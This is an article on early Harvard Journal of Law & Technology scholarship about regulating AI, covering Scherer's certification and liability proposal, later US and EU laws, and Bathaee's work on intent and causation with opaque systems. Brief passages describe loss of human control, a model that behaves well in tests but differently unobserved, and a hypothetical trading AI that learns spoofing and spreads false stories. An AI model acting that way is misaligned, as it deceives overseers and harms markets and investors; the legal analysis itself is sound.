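# The Harvard Journal of Law and Technology and early scholarship on regulating AI

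## The journal and the problem of regulating AI

Students at Harvard Law School edit and publish the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology (JOLT), which dates from 1988 and covers technology law from patents and privacy to antitrust and space law. Between 2016 and 2018 it published three articles that shaped legal debate about artificial intelligence (AI). Matthew Scherer asked which public bodies should regulate AI systems and who should pay when a system causes harm. Yavar Bathaee asked how courts can decide intent and causation when people cannot follow how a system reached its output. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed a way to explain automated decisions to the people they affect.

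The Harvard Journal of Law & Technology (JOLT) is open access, according to its *About Us* page. Its online companion, the JOLT Digest, publishes short summaries of recent legal developments, along with commentary by academics, practitioners and students.

Students choose the articles. The journal's *Submission* page describes a series of increasingly detailed reviews that takes three or four weeks, after which the Submissions Editor and the Editors-in-Chief make the final decision. Members of a submissions committee also run a "preemption check", a search for earlier work that makes the same argument. Articles are usually 20,000 to 30,000 words long, including footnotes, according to Wei's *Call for Submissions*. After the editors accept an article, students check it at "subcite" weekends. The journal's *Getting Involved* page says that first-year students spend four hours at these weekends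 correcting the substance, grammar and citation form of a forthcoming issue. Line editors lead the teams and pull the sources that the author cites. More than 150 students take part in the journal each year.

The library catalogue entry at Hong Kong Shue Yan University, *Harvard journal of law & technology*, marks the journal as "Refereed/Peer-reviewed". According to the same entry, students issue the journal, and JOLT's own description of its review includes no outside referee, so the label looks wrong in the scientific sense. A reader can reasonably assume that somebody has checked the footnotes against their sources. Student editors are less well placed to judge whether a proposed statute would work or whether the author has understood machine learning. Courts don't have to follow a law journal article, and its authority depends on whether judges, legislators and other scholars find it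 persuasive.

Citations give a rough measure of that. Washington & Lee's *W&L Law Journal Rankings* (2026) rank the top 400 American law journals using five years of citation data. In a 2023 comparison, the University of Oregon blog page *Law and Tech Rankings* put JOLT 32nd on the Washington and Lee list, the highest of the technology journals compared and one place above the Berkeley Technology Law Journal.

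AI has since become a regular subject in JOLT. In *Volume 38* (2024–2025), Benjamin Sobel writes on copyright, similarity and generative AI, and Justin Curl and Emily Hua write on adapting equal protection doctrine, the constitutional law on government discrimination, to AI systems. In *Volume 39, Number 1* (2025), Frank Pasquale and Vanna Carter consider software agents that handle people's privacy preferences. Lu (2025), in *Compute Monitoring*, examines how far the US Constitution lets the government monitor the computing power used to train AI. Hacohen and Elkin-Koren (2026), in *Majoritarian Signals*, propose that judges use generative AI as evidence of what most people understand by an open-ended legal standard. Also in *Volume 39, Number 2* (2026), Zihan Ni asks what happens to patent law's imaginary "person having ordinary skill in the art" when AI helps to discover drugs, and Michele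 Gilman writes on the consequences of fraud-detection algorithms.

### The legal terms

The three articles require familiarity with a few legal ideas, which one hypothetical accident can introduce. Suppose a driverless delivery van knocks down a cyclist, and her injuries cost her $100,000.

Ex ante regulation acts before harm occurs. For example, a licensing office might have kept the van off the road until it passed a safety test. Ex post regulation acts after harm occurs, mainly through tort law, which lets an injured person sue for compensation. Ex post regulation can also prevent harm, because a manufacturer that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to avoid them.

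If the cyclist sues for negligence, she has to prove that the defendant failed to take reasonable care, for example by never testing the van in heavy rain. Under strict liability, the defendant is liable for the harm it caused, however careful it was. Suppose a court finds that three companies share responsibility, with 60% assigned to the manufacturer, 30% to the software supplier and 10% to the map supplier. Under joint and several liability, the cyclist can collect the whole $100,000 from any one of them, and that company must then recover the others' shares. The rule matters most when one of the companies has gone bankrupt or is in a country where she cannot sue it.

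She must also show proximate cause. Every accident has many factual causes, so courts limit liability to harm linked closely enough to the defendant's conduct, which usually means harm that was foreseeable. If lightning hits the ambulance on the way to hospital, the van's manufacturer will probably not have to pay for the burns.

Some claims depend instead on a person's state of mind. If the manufacturer had published a false safety record, a claim of fraud would require proof that someone there knew it was false. This is an intent test, and Bathaee's article is mainly about what happens to such tests when people let a machine make the decision. The problem Scherer describes mostly concerns negligence and proximate cause, because both depend on what a careful person could have foreseen.

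### Why Scherer thought AI hard to regulate

Scherer, a practising attorney, wrote *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2016) when almost no law dealt with AI. A few American states had legislated on autonomous vehicles and drones, and virtually no court had worked out who is responsible when an AI system causes harm. He treated AI as a source of "public risk", a term Peter Huber coined in 1985 for dangers that are produced centrally or in bulk, spread widely, and cannot be directly understood or controlled by the people exposed to them. Nuclear power and industrial pollution were the standard cases. Scherer spends much of the article explaining why AI would be harder to govern than either had been.

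Scherer's first obstacle was defining AI. A regulator has to say what it regulates, and he found no definition that experts widely accepted. The difficulty was the word "intelligence", which people tend to define by reference to humans. Ideas of what counts as intelligence also changed as computers improved. Computers played passable chess by the 1960s and beat the best human player in 1997, and observers then concluded that playing chess had not been a sign of intelligence. Scherer quotes the AI pioneer John McCarthy's complaint that "As soon as it works, no one calls it AI anymore."

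In 2016, the most widely used approach defined an intelligent machine as one that acts to achieve goals. Scherer thought this only replaced one hard-to-define term with another. If having a goal requires intention, the definition raises the metaphysical question of whether machines can intend anything, but if a goal is any end that can be stated precisely, even a simple stamping machine has one. Defining AI as "rational action" was no better. It would include harmless chess programs and video-game opponents but exclude an erratic program whose unpredictability makes it dangerous. Scherer settled for a definition he admitted was circular, in which AI means machines that can do tasks that would require intelligence if a human did them.

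Scholars have made little progress on a definition since. *How AI Learned to Talk* (2024), a post on the legal blog Balkinization, still starts from the view that there is probably no single definition most of them would accept. Legislators have nevertheless defined AI, and they chose the kind of definition that Scherer distrusted. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 covers machine-based systems that operate with some autonomy and that infer from their input, in pursuit of explicit or implicit objectives, how to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions. The US National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 also refers to objectives, specifically human-defined ones. The EU Act's inference requirement excludes the stamping machine but is less effective at excluding harmless software. As Lu notes, however, the Act varies its obligations with the level of risk, so a program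 can count as AI and carry hardly any duties. Scherer had conceded that over- and under-inclusive definitions are nothing new to lawyers, and on this point his concession has held up better than his worry about defining AI.

Unforeseeable behaviour is a harder problem. Scherer's main example is C-Path, a machine-learning program for studying breast cancer tissue. Pathologists suspected that studying the stroma, the supportive tissue around a tumour, alongside the cancer cells might help with prognosis. In a large study, C-Path found that features of the stroma predicted outcomes better than features of the cancer cells, contrary to prevailing medical opinion. Scherer attributed this to the way computers search for answers rather than to creativity. People short of time settle for a satisfactory answer, whereas a computer can search many more possibilities and has none of the habits that lead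 people to dismiss some of them early. Designers want that capacity and have a commercial reason to build it in, so they may intend a system to produce surprises without foreseeing any particular one.

C-Path is a mild example because doctors could examine its surprising finding before anyone acted on it. A court would have more trouble with surprising conduct, especially by systems that keep learning after they are sold. Scherer suggested that such a system's later experiences could count as a "superseding cause", an intervening event that relieves a careless defendant of liability even though the defendant's conduct contributed to the harm. Suppose the delivery van drives safely when it leaves the factory, then learns from months in one city's traffic to edge through red lights. The manufacturer will argue that it could not have predicted what the van would experience in those months, and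 if the court agrees, the cyclist may have nobody to sue.

Much depends on how the court describes the event. It was perhaps unforeseeable that this van would learn this habit on these streets, but it was foreseeable that a van built to learn from traffic might pick up something dangerous. Scherer quotes the law professor Jack Balkin making a similar point, that some injury is foreseeable whenever a new technology arrives, though how and when it happens may not be. The superseding-cause argument works only if the court adopts the narrow description, and Scherer's observation that designers intend their systems to behave unexpectedly is a good reason to prefer the broad one. The argument is also weaker where the manufacturer writes and sends out every update itself, since it then controls what changes.

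Scherer's next concern was that people could lose control of an AI system through a malfunction, a security breach, the computer's faster reactions or flawed programming. He distinguished a loss of local control, when the people legally responsible for a system can no longer control it, from a loss of general control, when no human can. If a hacker takes over the delivery van, the company loses local control, but a human still controls the van. Losing general control is more serious, but Scherer did not think it dangerous in itself. If the system's objectives matched the public's, the public might not be harmed. He doubted that anyone could guarantee such a match, because human values are hard to define precisely. In an example he borrowed from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook, a system told to minimise human suffering might conclude that the surest method is to have no humans.

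Scherer's other example, the "flash crash" of 2010, may seem less far-fetched. Interacting trading algorithms moved markets heavily within a very short time, which supports the narrower point that machines can act faster than their supervisors can intervene. Scherer acknowledged that stock trades can be reversed, at least in theory, but many other actions cannot. This difference affects the choice of legal tool. Compensation is some use to an injured cyclist but would be little use after a catastrophe, and Scherer thought risks on that scale required action beforehand.

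However, a regulator can act beforehand only if it can find the developers, and Scherer thought four features of AI research would probably prevent that.

| Feature | Meaning | Scherer's illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Discreet | Developers need little visible infrastructure | A contributor can work from a garage, a dorm room or the lobby of a train station |
| Diffuse | People working on a single component may be far apart | On one day in April 2015, nine users in at least four countries made nineteen changes to scikit-learn, a free machine-learning library |
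| Discrete | Different people build the components at different times and places, without coordinating | A firm combines off-the-shelf software and hardware whose makers knew nothing of its project |
| Opaque | Makers can keep the inner workings secret, and outsiders may be unable to reverse-engineer them | Mechanics understand how a car's 30,000 or so parts interact, while even the distributor of an AI system might miss a defect in its design |

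A nuclear plant largely lacks the first three features. It is expensive and fixed in place, and its staff have to work on site, so regulators had little difficulty learning who was creating a risk and where. If a country regulated AI strictly, firms might move the work abroad. These features also make it harder to sue. The cyclist could face dozens of possible defendants, some of whom wrote their code years before anyone thought of the van, and a court might hesitate to say that they should have foreseen her accident.

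### The forecast that developers would stay visible

Scherer still saw ways to regulate AI. Car makers have long used parts from many companies, and courts have developed rules for dividing liability among them, which makes discreteness less of a problem. To address opacity, he suggested that legislatures require firms to publish the code and specifications of AI systems they sell, or reward openness with tax incentives or limited liability. His full proposal, a certifying agency under a statute he called the Artificial Intelligence Development Act (AIDA), builds on the same idea of reward. Discreet and diffuse development seemed harder to deal with, but he predicted that the most important work would come from large, visible organisations.

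Scherer gave two reasons for this, money and computing power. Google had paid $500 million for the British company DeepMind in January 2014, one of more than a dozen AI and robotics companies it bought in two years, and IBM, Facebook and Microsoft all had large projects of their own. His argument about computing power was conditional, since nobody yet knew how much advanced AI would need. He cited an estimate that the human brain performs about 10^18 operations a second, roughly thirty times the speed of the fastest supercomputer of 2015. Governments, large research institutions and large companies ran nearly all machines of that class. If progress depended on such machines, these organizations might be the only builders of strong AI for many years.

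The prediction has largely held. The most capable models come from a few companies that regulators can easily identify. Scherer was right about the kind of organisation, though two of these companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, did not yet exist when he posted a draft of the article in May 2015. Computing power did prove crucial. Lu describes it as measurable and highly concentrated in the AI supply chain, and names Amazon, Microsoft and Google as dominant in the cloud market, where customers rent it.

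Governments have built rules on that fact. In January 2024 the US Department of Commerce proposed that American cloud companies report any foreign customer who trained a large AI model with potential for malicious cyber activity. Reports would have included the customer's name, address, means of payment, telephone numbers and internet addresses. These details are the "who" and "where" that Scherer feared regulators would lose, and cloud companies would have supplied them without inspectors having to search for developers. The presidential order behind the proposal was revoked after the change of administration, and California's governor vetoed a bill with a computing threshold. The EU's AI Act did become law, and it places strict requirements on models that pose "systemic risk", a category based on the amount of computing used in training. A computing threshold also avoids the problem of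 defining AI, because an official can count operations without deciding what intelligence is.

Regulators may know who is training a model without knowing what it can do. The large cloud companies offer encryption and "confidential computing", which isolates a customer's data in secure hardware during processing, and a customer who uses both can prevent the provider from seeing the data. Lu argues that the government may constitutionally require providers to report measurements such as processing power and training time. She says that forcing them to open up encrypted data could be an unreasonable search, and that forcing them to write decryption tools would probably be compelled speech. If she is right, the law can fairly easily make AI development less discreet, but much of its opacity will remain.

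Scherer's forecast also concerned the building of AI systems, and it applies less well to what happens to them afterwards. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers produced by training that determine how a model behaves. Anyone with suitable hardware can then download the model, alter it and run it privately. Training the original may have taken a conspicuous amount of computing, but adapting it takes far less, so the work becomes discreet and diffuse again. The cyclist might easily identify the company that released the model inside the van but have no means of finding whoever modified it before the accident. Computing thresholds also become less effective as training methods improve, because developers can reach a given level of ability with fewer operations, and models that would once have exceeded a fixed threshold will fall below it.

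## Setting up a regulator and a liability regime

Scherer believed that nobody had yet asked which public institutions were best suited to regulating AI. He compared national legislatures, administrative agencies, and courts applying tort law. He left out state legislatures because AI work moves so easily that one state could regulate only a small part of it. He also thought a treaty unlikely unless national systems came first or countries agreed that AI posed a catastrophic risk. Because money buys influence in all three institutions, through lobbying or better-funded litigation, he did not treat this as a weakness of any one of them.

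### Legislatures, agencies and courts

Legislators have the best claim to settle questions of value, such as how much public risk to accept and whether the police or the army should ever leave a decision to a machine, because voters elect them. They are less suited to technical questions, because they learn about a technology from lobbyists and from hearings that only committee members attend, and they have little time for either. After the 2012 elections, the Democratic Party's congressional campaign committee advised new members to spend four to five hours a day on fundraising and outreach calls. Scherer therefore wanted legislators to set the goals and delegate the details, while keeping control through budgets, hearings and the power to take back the authority they had delegated.

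Legislators can design an agency from scratch for a single industry. Its staff can specialise, investigate on their own initiative and write rules before anyone gets hurt. However, Scherer conceded that AI weakens these advantages. When a technology is young, most of the people who understand it are building it, and they can earn more by staying in industry. Knowledge also goes out of date as research changes direction, and an expert in computer vision may be a poor judge of a language system. Federal rulemaking requires a regulatory analysis, approval from a White House office and public comment, so a rule may arrive after a product has caused harm or become obsolete. Independence from politics also makes an agency less answerable to voters.

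Courts are good at finding out what happened in a particular case. Lawyers can force a company to hand over its design documents, and judges have long experience dividing blame among several firms. But courts have to wait until somebody sues, and it may be years before the law in any one state is clear. They also see an unrepresentative sample of cases. An investor whose AI system made one terrible investment but a profit overall has little reason to sue, so courts seldom see such cases, however common they are. Scherer also did not think expert witnesses could correct this bias, since a litigant with enough money can find a qualified expert to support almost any position.

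The comparison makes a good case for letting courts decide who pays. The case for an agency is weaker, because an agency's main advantage is expertise, which Scherer expected to be scarce in government. His better argument is that an expert witness works for one side, whereas an agency's engineer has no client to please and works beside colleagues who can spot a bad argument.

### How AIDA would work

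AIDA would begin by stating its purpose, which is to ensure that AI is safe, secure, controllable by people, and aligned with human interests. The statute would create an agency with a policymaking board and a certification staff. The executive would appoint the board's members with the legislature's approval, and Scherer wanted AI experts on both the board and the staff. The board would define AI and review the definition periodically, but the legislature would have to ratify it because the definition determines how far the agency's power extends.

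Suppose the maker of the delivery van from the earlier example wants a certificate. It first tests the van's software in a closed environment under the agency's rules, which exempt the tests from strict liability. It then submits the complete source code, a description of every hardware and software environment it tested in, the results, and anything else relevant to safety. The agency runs its own tests and compares the van with published standards. Scherer's examples are standards for the risk of physical harm, "goal alignment" and mechanisms for human control.

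The agency could limit the certificate to certain settings or safety procedures, such as daytime deliveries with a remote supervisor. A fast-track process would cover new versions, much as the US Food and Drug Administration has a shorter process for generic drugs. Another would cover certified systems that a company wanted to use in a new setting, such as aircraft instead of road vehicles. Programs already in commercial operation twelve months before the law's enactment would normally be exempt, though the agency could set up a separate review for dangerous ones. Scherer did not settle whether an exempt program would keep its exemption after a major update, an important omission for software.

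Scherer's examples of testing rules are also hard to apply. They might bar tests on networked computers, on robots that can manipulate physical objects, and on systems above some threshold of computing power. These limits would help contain an accident, but a driverless van is a robot, so its maker could test it only in simulation, and the most capable AI models need a great deal of computing power to run. The agency would probably have to allow testing in stages, first in simulation, then on a private track, and then on public roads with a safety driver. AIDA would allow this, since Scherer's list was only illustrative and he wanted the agency to be able to change testing rules immediately and take public comments afterwards.

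A company could still sell an AI system without a certificate. Scherer did not want to give the agency the FDA's power to ban products, and relied on liability instead. If a certified system caused harm, the injured person would have to prove negligence in its design, manufacture or operation. If she won and every company involved was insolvent, she could claim the shortfall from a fund administered by the agency. The agency would also have to publish a report on any successful negligence claim about a certified design, like the reports investigators write after air accidents. If an uncertified system caused harm, everyone in the chain of development, distribution, sale and operation would face strict, joint and several liability.

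Companies would often disagree about whether the system that caused harm was the one the agency had certified. Scherer proposed that courts settle this in a pretrial hearing by finding the point at which the product departed from its certified version. Companies responsible up to that point would keep their protection, and those responsible afterwards would face strict liability. This works well if a distributor has replaced the van's braking software, but less well if the van has learned to edge through red lights, because nobody modified it on a particular day. If the agency certified the learning process along with the software, the maker would keep its protection whatever the van learned. Otherwise, the van might no longer match its certified version within its first week on the road.

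### What a certificate would be worth

An invented example shows how strong the incentive would be. A company sells an AI system that has a 2% chance each year of causing $10 million in harm, and the injured people could prove negligence in 30% of cases. Without a certificate, the company's expected liability is 2% of $10 million, or $200,000 a year. With one, it pays only when they can prove negligence, so its expected liability falls to 30% of that, or $60,000. Ignoring legal fees, certification saves the company money if it costs less than $140,000 a year.

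The calculation assumes that the company can pay. A lone developer worth $1 million can lose no more than that, however much harm the system does.

| | Company able to pay $10 million | Lone developer worth $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| Expected yearly liability, uncertified | $200,000 | $20,000 |
| Expected yearly liability, certified | $60,000 | $6,000 |
| Most it would pay for certification | $140,000 | $14,000 |

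The two systems are equally dangerous, but the lone developer has a tenth of the incentive to get its system certified. If certification costs $50,000 a year, only the large company will apply.

Joint liability can correct much of this problem. Suppose a large delivery company operates the lone developer's system without a certificate. The injured people can collect the whole $10 million from the delivery company, which can recover at most $1 million from the developer. The delivery company's expected loss is therefore $180,000 a year, and the two firms' combined expected loss is again $200,000. A sensible delivery company would refuse to buy the system, demand a lower price, or pay for the certification itself. Scherer expected joint liability to have this effect on distributors, sellers and operators.

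Joint liability does not help if no firm in the chain has enough money to pay damages, for example because the developer sells directly to small users. Scherer's strict liability applies to uncertified programs offered for commercial sale or use, so a developer who gives a model away might escape it. A large enough catastrophe would exceed the assets of every company involved. Scherer mentioned compulsory insurance as an alternative to AIDA, but it would work better as an addition. An insurer covering the whole $10 million would have to charge the lone developer about $200,000 a year for an uncertified system, so the developer would have the same reason as a large company to seek certification.

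If certification leaves the danger unchanged, the large company's $140,000 saving comes at the expense of the people its system injures, who go uncompensated in the 70% of cases in which they cannot prove negligence. Certification is worthwhile for society only if the agency's testing prevents enough harm. If testing halved the yearly chance of an accident, expected harm would fall by $100,000, but injured people would still bear $70,000 of what remained, whereas under strict liability the company would have paid all of it. The lone developer's victims, by contrast, could expect to recover $60,000 a year if the system were certified, most of it from the agency's fund, but only $20,000 if it were not.

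### Reception and California's experiment

People concerned about long-term risks from AI took an early interest in the article. Scherer thanked Daniel Dewey and Luke Muehlhauser, who both worked on such risks, for comments on drafts. The legal philosopher John Danaher discussed a draft in two blog posts in 2015, one on the problems of regulating AI and the other on whether any institution was competent to do it. Scherer described AIDA as the start of a conversation and named several alternatives, including a government programme to subsidise safety research and a law treating an AI system as a legal person that owns assets and can be sued. He thought compulsory approval on the FDA's model might be necessary if AI posed a catastrophic risk.

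Two of the main objections concern liability. Bathaee argued that strict liability is a poor fit for systems whose behaviour their makers cannot predict, and that it would discourage smaller developers in particular. Under AIDA, these developers could avoid strict liability by having their systems certified, but only if they could afford certification. The opposite objection is that certification would protect companies too much. California's legislature faced this objection when it considered Senate Bill 813 (SB 813).

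As introduced in 2025, SB 813 would have let California's Attorney General designate private bodies to certify AI models and applications. Certification would have been a complete defence to claims for personal injury or property damage, except where the misconduct was intentional. The California Senate Judiciary Committee, in *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), objected that immunity removes a reason to take care and makes injured people absorb losses they are not responsible for. It also noted that the bill's sponsor, the organisation Fathom, hoped to become a certifying body. Both the California Chamber of Commerce and the Consumer Attorneys of California opposed the bill.

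AIDA is less open to this objection because it keeps negligence claims against certified systems. Scherer raised the liability of uncertified systems to strict liability, so he could reward certification by lowering it to negligence. SB 813 left uncertified systems under ordinary law, where an injured person often has to prove negligence anyway, so it could reward certification only by reducing liability further. A later version, summarised in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), replaced the complete defence with a presumption that the developer of a certified system had taken reasonable care, which the injured person could rebut. This was closer to AIDA but gave developers less reason to seek certification.

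The legislature eventually dropped the reward, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 9 September 2026. The law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for "independent verification organizations", auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks, which developers do not have to use. If somebody sues over harm from an AI system, an audit under a standard identified through the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action", so a developer can show it to a jury, but the jury need not find it persuasive. CIO Dive reported that Newsom also signed a bill creating a state registry of AI auditors.

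Lawmakers also faced the shortage of expertise that Scherer predicted. An earlier version of SB 813 would have had a seven-member commission write the standards. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, in *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), quotes the Chamber of Commerce's objection that no seven people could know enough about medicine, finance, transport and every other field that uses AI. The final law drops the commission and requires the agency to convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. This brings in knowledge that the state lacks, but it also lets the industry help write the standards that auditors will apply to it.

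### Other laws and bills

Two bills in the US Senate each resemble a different half of AIDA. The *RISE Act of 2025* would give developers immunity from civil claims over errors their products make while licensed professionals, such as doctors or lawyers, are using them to serve clients. To qualify, a developer would have to publish technical documentation and the instructions that shape the product's behaviour, and update them within 30 days of releasing a new version or discovering a serious new fault. Immunity would not cover recklessness or wilful misconduct. Scherer had also suggested limiting the liability of companies that make their systems more transparent. AIDA, however, would require a system to be tested before its developer received any protection, and a careless developer would remain liable.

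The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act*, also introduced in 2025, relies on lawsuits rather than certification. Developers would be liable for negligent design and inadequate warnings, and strictly liable for products in a defective and unreasonably dangerous condition. This strict liability is narrower than AIDA's, under which the injured person would not have to prove a defect. The bill does directly address two of Scherer's difficulties. If the developer is insolvent or beyond the court's reach, the injured person can recover from the business that deployed the system, which can then pursue the developer. The bill also treats "unexpected skills or behaviors" as part of a product's design, and counts only a deliberate change by the deployer as a "substantial modification". The maker of the van that learned to edge through red lights would therefore find it hard to avoid liability by arguing that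 the van learned this on the road.

Neither bill had progressed beyond introduction by 3 August 2026, according to Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026). Nor had the FRONTIER Act, a House bill that would go further than AIDA. It would have the Department of Commerce license private verifiers and require very large developers to retain one to assess how they manage catastrophic risks. It would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

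| Measure | Who checks the system | Main legal consequence | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIDA | A federal agency | Negligence if certified, strict liability if not | Academic proposal, 2016 |
| SB 813 | Private auditors, if the developer chooses | A court may consider the audit | Signed September 2026 |
| RISE Act | Nobody; the developer publishes documents | Immunity for errors in professional use | Introduced, as of August 2026 |
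| AI LEAD Act | Nobody in advance | Negligence, and strict liability for defects | Introduced, as of August 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act | Licensed private verifiers | Civil penalties and possible suspension | Introduced, as of August 2026 |

Some developers have come to favour stronger powers than Scherer proposed. In June 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for regulation modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, with compulsory testing by qualified third parties and power to block the release of models that fail. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection contrasts this with the company's position in 2024, when it supported third-party testing but thought it too early to say what the standards should be. AIDA would have let a company release a dangerous model and pay for the harm, which makes little sense if the harm might exceed what the company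 could pay.

The European Union has moved towards ordinary product liability. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make fault-based claims easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025. The EU's Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, treats software, including AI, as a product and makes manufacturers strictly liable for defects. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. A manufacturer can remain liable for defects that appear after sale if they result from updates or learning under its control. As with the AI LEAD Act, strict liability depends on a defect rather than on whether the maker skipped certification.

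These resemblances do not prove that legislators borrowed from Scherer, and the measures have other known origins. In *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney traces SB 813's independent assessments to a recommendation by the governor's expert panel on AI. The findings in the AI LEAD Act draw on product liability law, and those in the RISE Act draw on the duties professionals owe their clients. Scherer took parts of AIDA from drug approval and air accident investigation, so later drafters could have reached similar designs without reading him.

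### Certifying goal alignment

Goal alignment is the hardest of Scherer's suggested standards to certify. An agency can measure how often a van brakes in time for a cyclist, but to certify that a system's goals match people's interests, it would have to predict how the system will behave in untested situations. Closed testing excludes many of the situations that matter. The source code that AIDA requires would help less than Scherer probably expected, because a modern model's behaviour depends mainly on its weights, which even its developers cannot read like ordinary code.

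Testing what a system can do is easier than testing what it will choose to do. Amodei's proposal covers four risks: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the others worse. Testers can look for dangerous abilities by asking a model to attempt difficult tasks. Loss of control also depends on how the model would act if nobody were watching, which good behavior in a test doesn't establish. Under a policy framework that Anthropic published with the essay, an independent evaluator would examine the developer's models and unredacted risk report, then publish an opinion on whether the report's evidence is adequate. In an opinion, the evaluator can report weak evidence or disagreement, whereas a certifier can only grant or refuse a certificate.

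California's lawmakers required less of verification organisations as they revised SB 813. Under the version the Assembly committee considered in July 2026, these organisations had to be able to verify that a system "has achieved and will maintain" an appropriate level of risk. The enacted law requires expertise in assessing risks and choosing methods to assess them, and the state must publish a notice that it is not endorsing any AI system. Industry groups had told the legislature that AI auditing was "virtually non-existent" as a profession. They had an interest in saying so because they were opposing a bill at the time, but the law gives the state until 2028 to decide who counts as qualified, which suggests that their claim had some merit.

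A mistaken certificate would do more damage under AIDA than under California's law, because the maker would be liable only for negligence, not strictly liable, for the harm the agency had failed to foresee. Scherer's limited certificates suggest a remedy. The agency could certify the van's braking and steering, which it can test, and the statute could limit the reduced liability to accidents involving those functions. The maker would remain strictly liable if the van caused harm by pursuing a goal nobody intended.

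## Proving intent and causation when the system is opaque

Under AIDA, a person injured by a certified system would still have to prove negligence, and many other claims depend on what somebody knew or intended. In *The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation*, Bathaee (2018) argued that such claims may fail when nobody can explain how an AI system reaches its decisions. Lawyers usually prove a state of mind with emails, testimony and conduct. That evidence may reveal little about a decision that no person made and the system's designer did not expect.

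Bathaee, a practising lawyer with a degree in computer science, illustrates the problem with an imaginary trading system built from neural networks. Its designer gives it share prices, news feeds and a Twitter account, and instructs it only to make a profit. Within months it is consistently profitable. It places orders rapidly and withdraws many of them, and it has learned to retweet news stories before and after it trades. The designer cannot tell why it does these things. One day the price of a share crashes within seconds and the system makes money. Investors sue for securities fraud, alleging that the withdrawn orders were fakes meant to move the price and that the retweeted stories were false.

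### How opaque the system is

A court would first need to know how much anyone can find out about the system. Some models are easy to interpret. If a formula predicts a runner's mile time as A × height + B × weight + C × age, then A, B and C show how much each factor counts. Bathaee describes two ways machine learning loses this clarity.

One source of opacity is complexity. A deep neural network passes data through layers of simple connected units, and no single unit holds a distinct part of the decision. Researchers can sometimes find a group of units that responds to an eye or an arm in a photograph, but often people can't interpret the pattern. Bathaee compares what a network learns to knowing how to ride a bicycle, which a rider cannot teach a beginner through a set of instructions.

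The other is dimensionality, which he explains with the support vector machine, an older and simpler kind of model. Suppose it has to predict a person's sex from height and weight. It plots everyone in its training data on a graph and draws the line that separates men from women with the widest possible gap on either side. Anyone can look at the graph and see what the model is doing. With three variables the line becomes a plane, and with seventeen or a thousand nobody can picture the boundary. The boundary may also curve, so that one variable matters only when several others have particular values.

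Bathaee calls a system a strong black box if nobody can discover, even by experimenting on it afterwards, how it reached a decision, which information determined the result, or how its variables rank in importance. With a weak black box, experiments can produce a rough ranking. If the trading system were a weak black box, an expert might learn what sort of story was useful to it, but still could not reconstruct its strategy or say what any one story contributed to a trade. Bathaee treats the two categories as idealisations, and real systems may fall between them.

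### Which test the law applies

How much opacity matters depends on what the claimant has to prove. Bathaee's "effect intent" tests, which are common in the law on market manipulation, require proof that a person meant to bring about a prohibited result. The trading system's designer told it to make a profit, which is lawful, and never told it to place fake orders. The designer may have been careless in not forbidding them, but carelessness does not satisfy the test.

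*United States v. Coscia* shows the kind of evidence of intent that the investors would lack. In 2011 Michael Coscia, a commodities trader, used two programs he had commissioned to place a small order at the price he wanted and large orders on the other side of the market. The large orders created an illusion of supply or demand, which moved the price so that the small order went through, and the programs then cancelled the large ones. One cycle of buying and selling took about two-thirds of a second, and the scheme earned $1.4 million in about ten weeks. This is "spoofing", which US law defines as bidding or offering with the intent to cancel before execution. The programmer, Jeremiah Park, testified that Coscia had asked for something that would act "like a decoy". A jury convicted Coscia, and the judge sentenced him to three years in prison.

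Bathaee says that the conviction rested on Park's testimony. According to Law360 (2017), Judge Kenneth Ripple also pointed to it as critical when the appeals court heard the case. In its written opinion, however, the court also relied on trading data. Ripple wrote in *USA v. Michael Coscia* (2017) that about 36% of Coscia's small orders on the Chicago exchange were filled, compared with 0.08% of his large ones. Only 0.57% of his large orders stayed open for more than a second, compared with 65% of those from other high-frequency traders. The court held that no single piece of evidence necessarily proved spoofing, but that the evidence as a whole was enough.

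The investors could collect the same kind of statistics about the trading system, but these would show only that the system cancels orders, not that anyone asked it to. Coscia's figures, by contrast, showed that his programs did what he had ordered. The designer's defence that nobody expected this behaviour would be much weaker after six profitable months than on the first day. Bathaee suggests that a trader who sees a system repeatedly placing and cancelling orders, suspects spoofing and chooses not to look into it may be "willfully blind", which courts can treat as knowledge.

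"Basis intent" tests examine a person's reasons. In *Omnicare* (2015), the US Supreme Court held that an opinion in a company's securities filing can mislead investors if it omits important facts about how the company formed it. Bathaee imagines a bank that uses AI to value the houses behind its mortgage securities. An investor suspects that the AI ignored floor area. The bank can show that it supplied the figures, but nobody can show whether the AI gave them proper weight. The trading system raises the same problem, because some courts treat an ordinary market trade as manipulation only if it had no legitimate economic reason. The designer can point to thousands of normal trades, but nobody can determine why the system made the others.

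A "gatekeeping intent" test can stop a claim near the start. Under *Washington v. Davis* (1976), a neutral law that burdens one race more than another is constitutional unless the claimant shows discriminatory intent. Bathaee's example is a judge who follows sentencing advice from an AI trained on biased past sentences. A defendant can show unequal results, but the judge did not intend to discriminate and the software has no intent, so the case may end before an expert examines the software. The investors face a similar risk because they have to allege fraudulent intent at the outset. Courts have dismissed early suits over high-frequency trading for failing to do so.

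Causation is a problem even where intent is irrelevant. Bathaee calls foreseeability tests such as proximate cause "conduct-regulating" causation. He argues that if the designer could not predict the system's strategy, a reasonable person could not have predicted the crash. Like Scherer's argument about learning systems, this argument depends on how narrowly the court describes the harm. This crash was hard to foresee, but it was easy to foresee that a trading program with a Twitter account might post something false.

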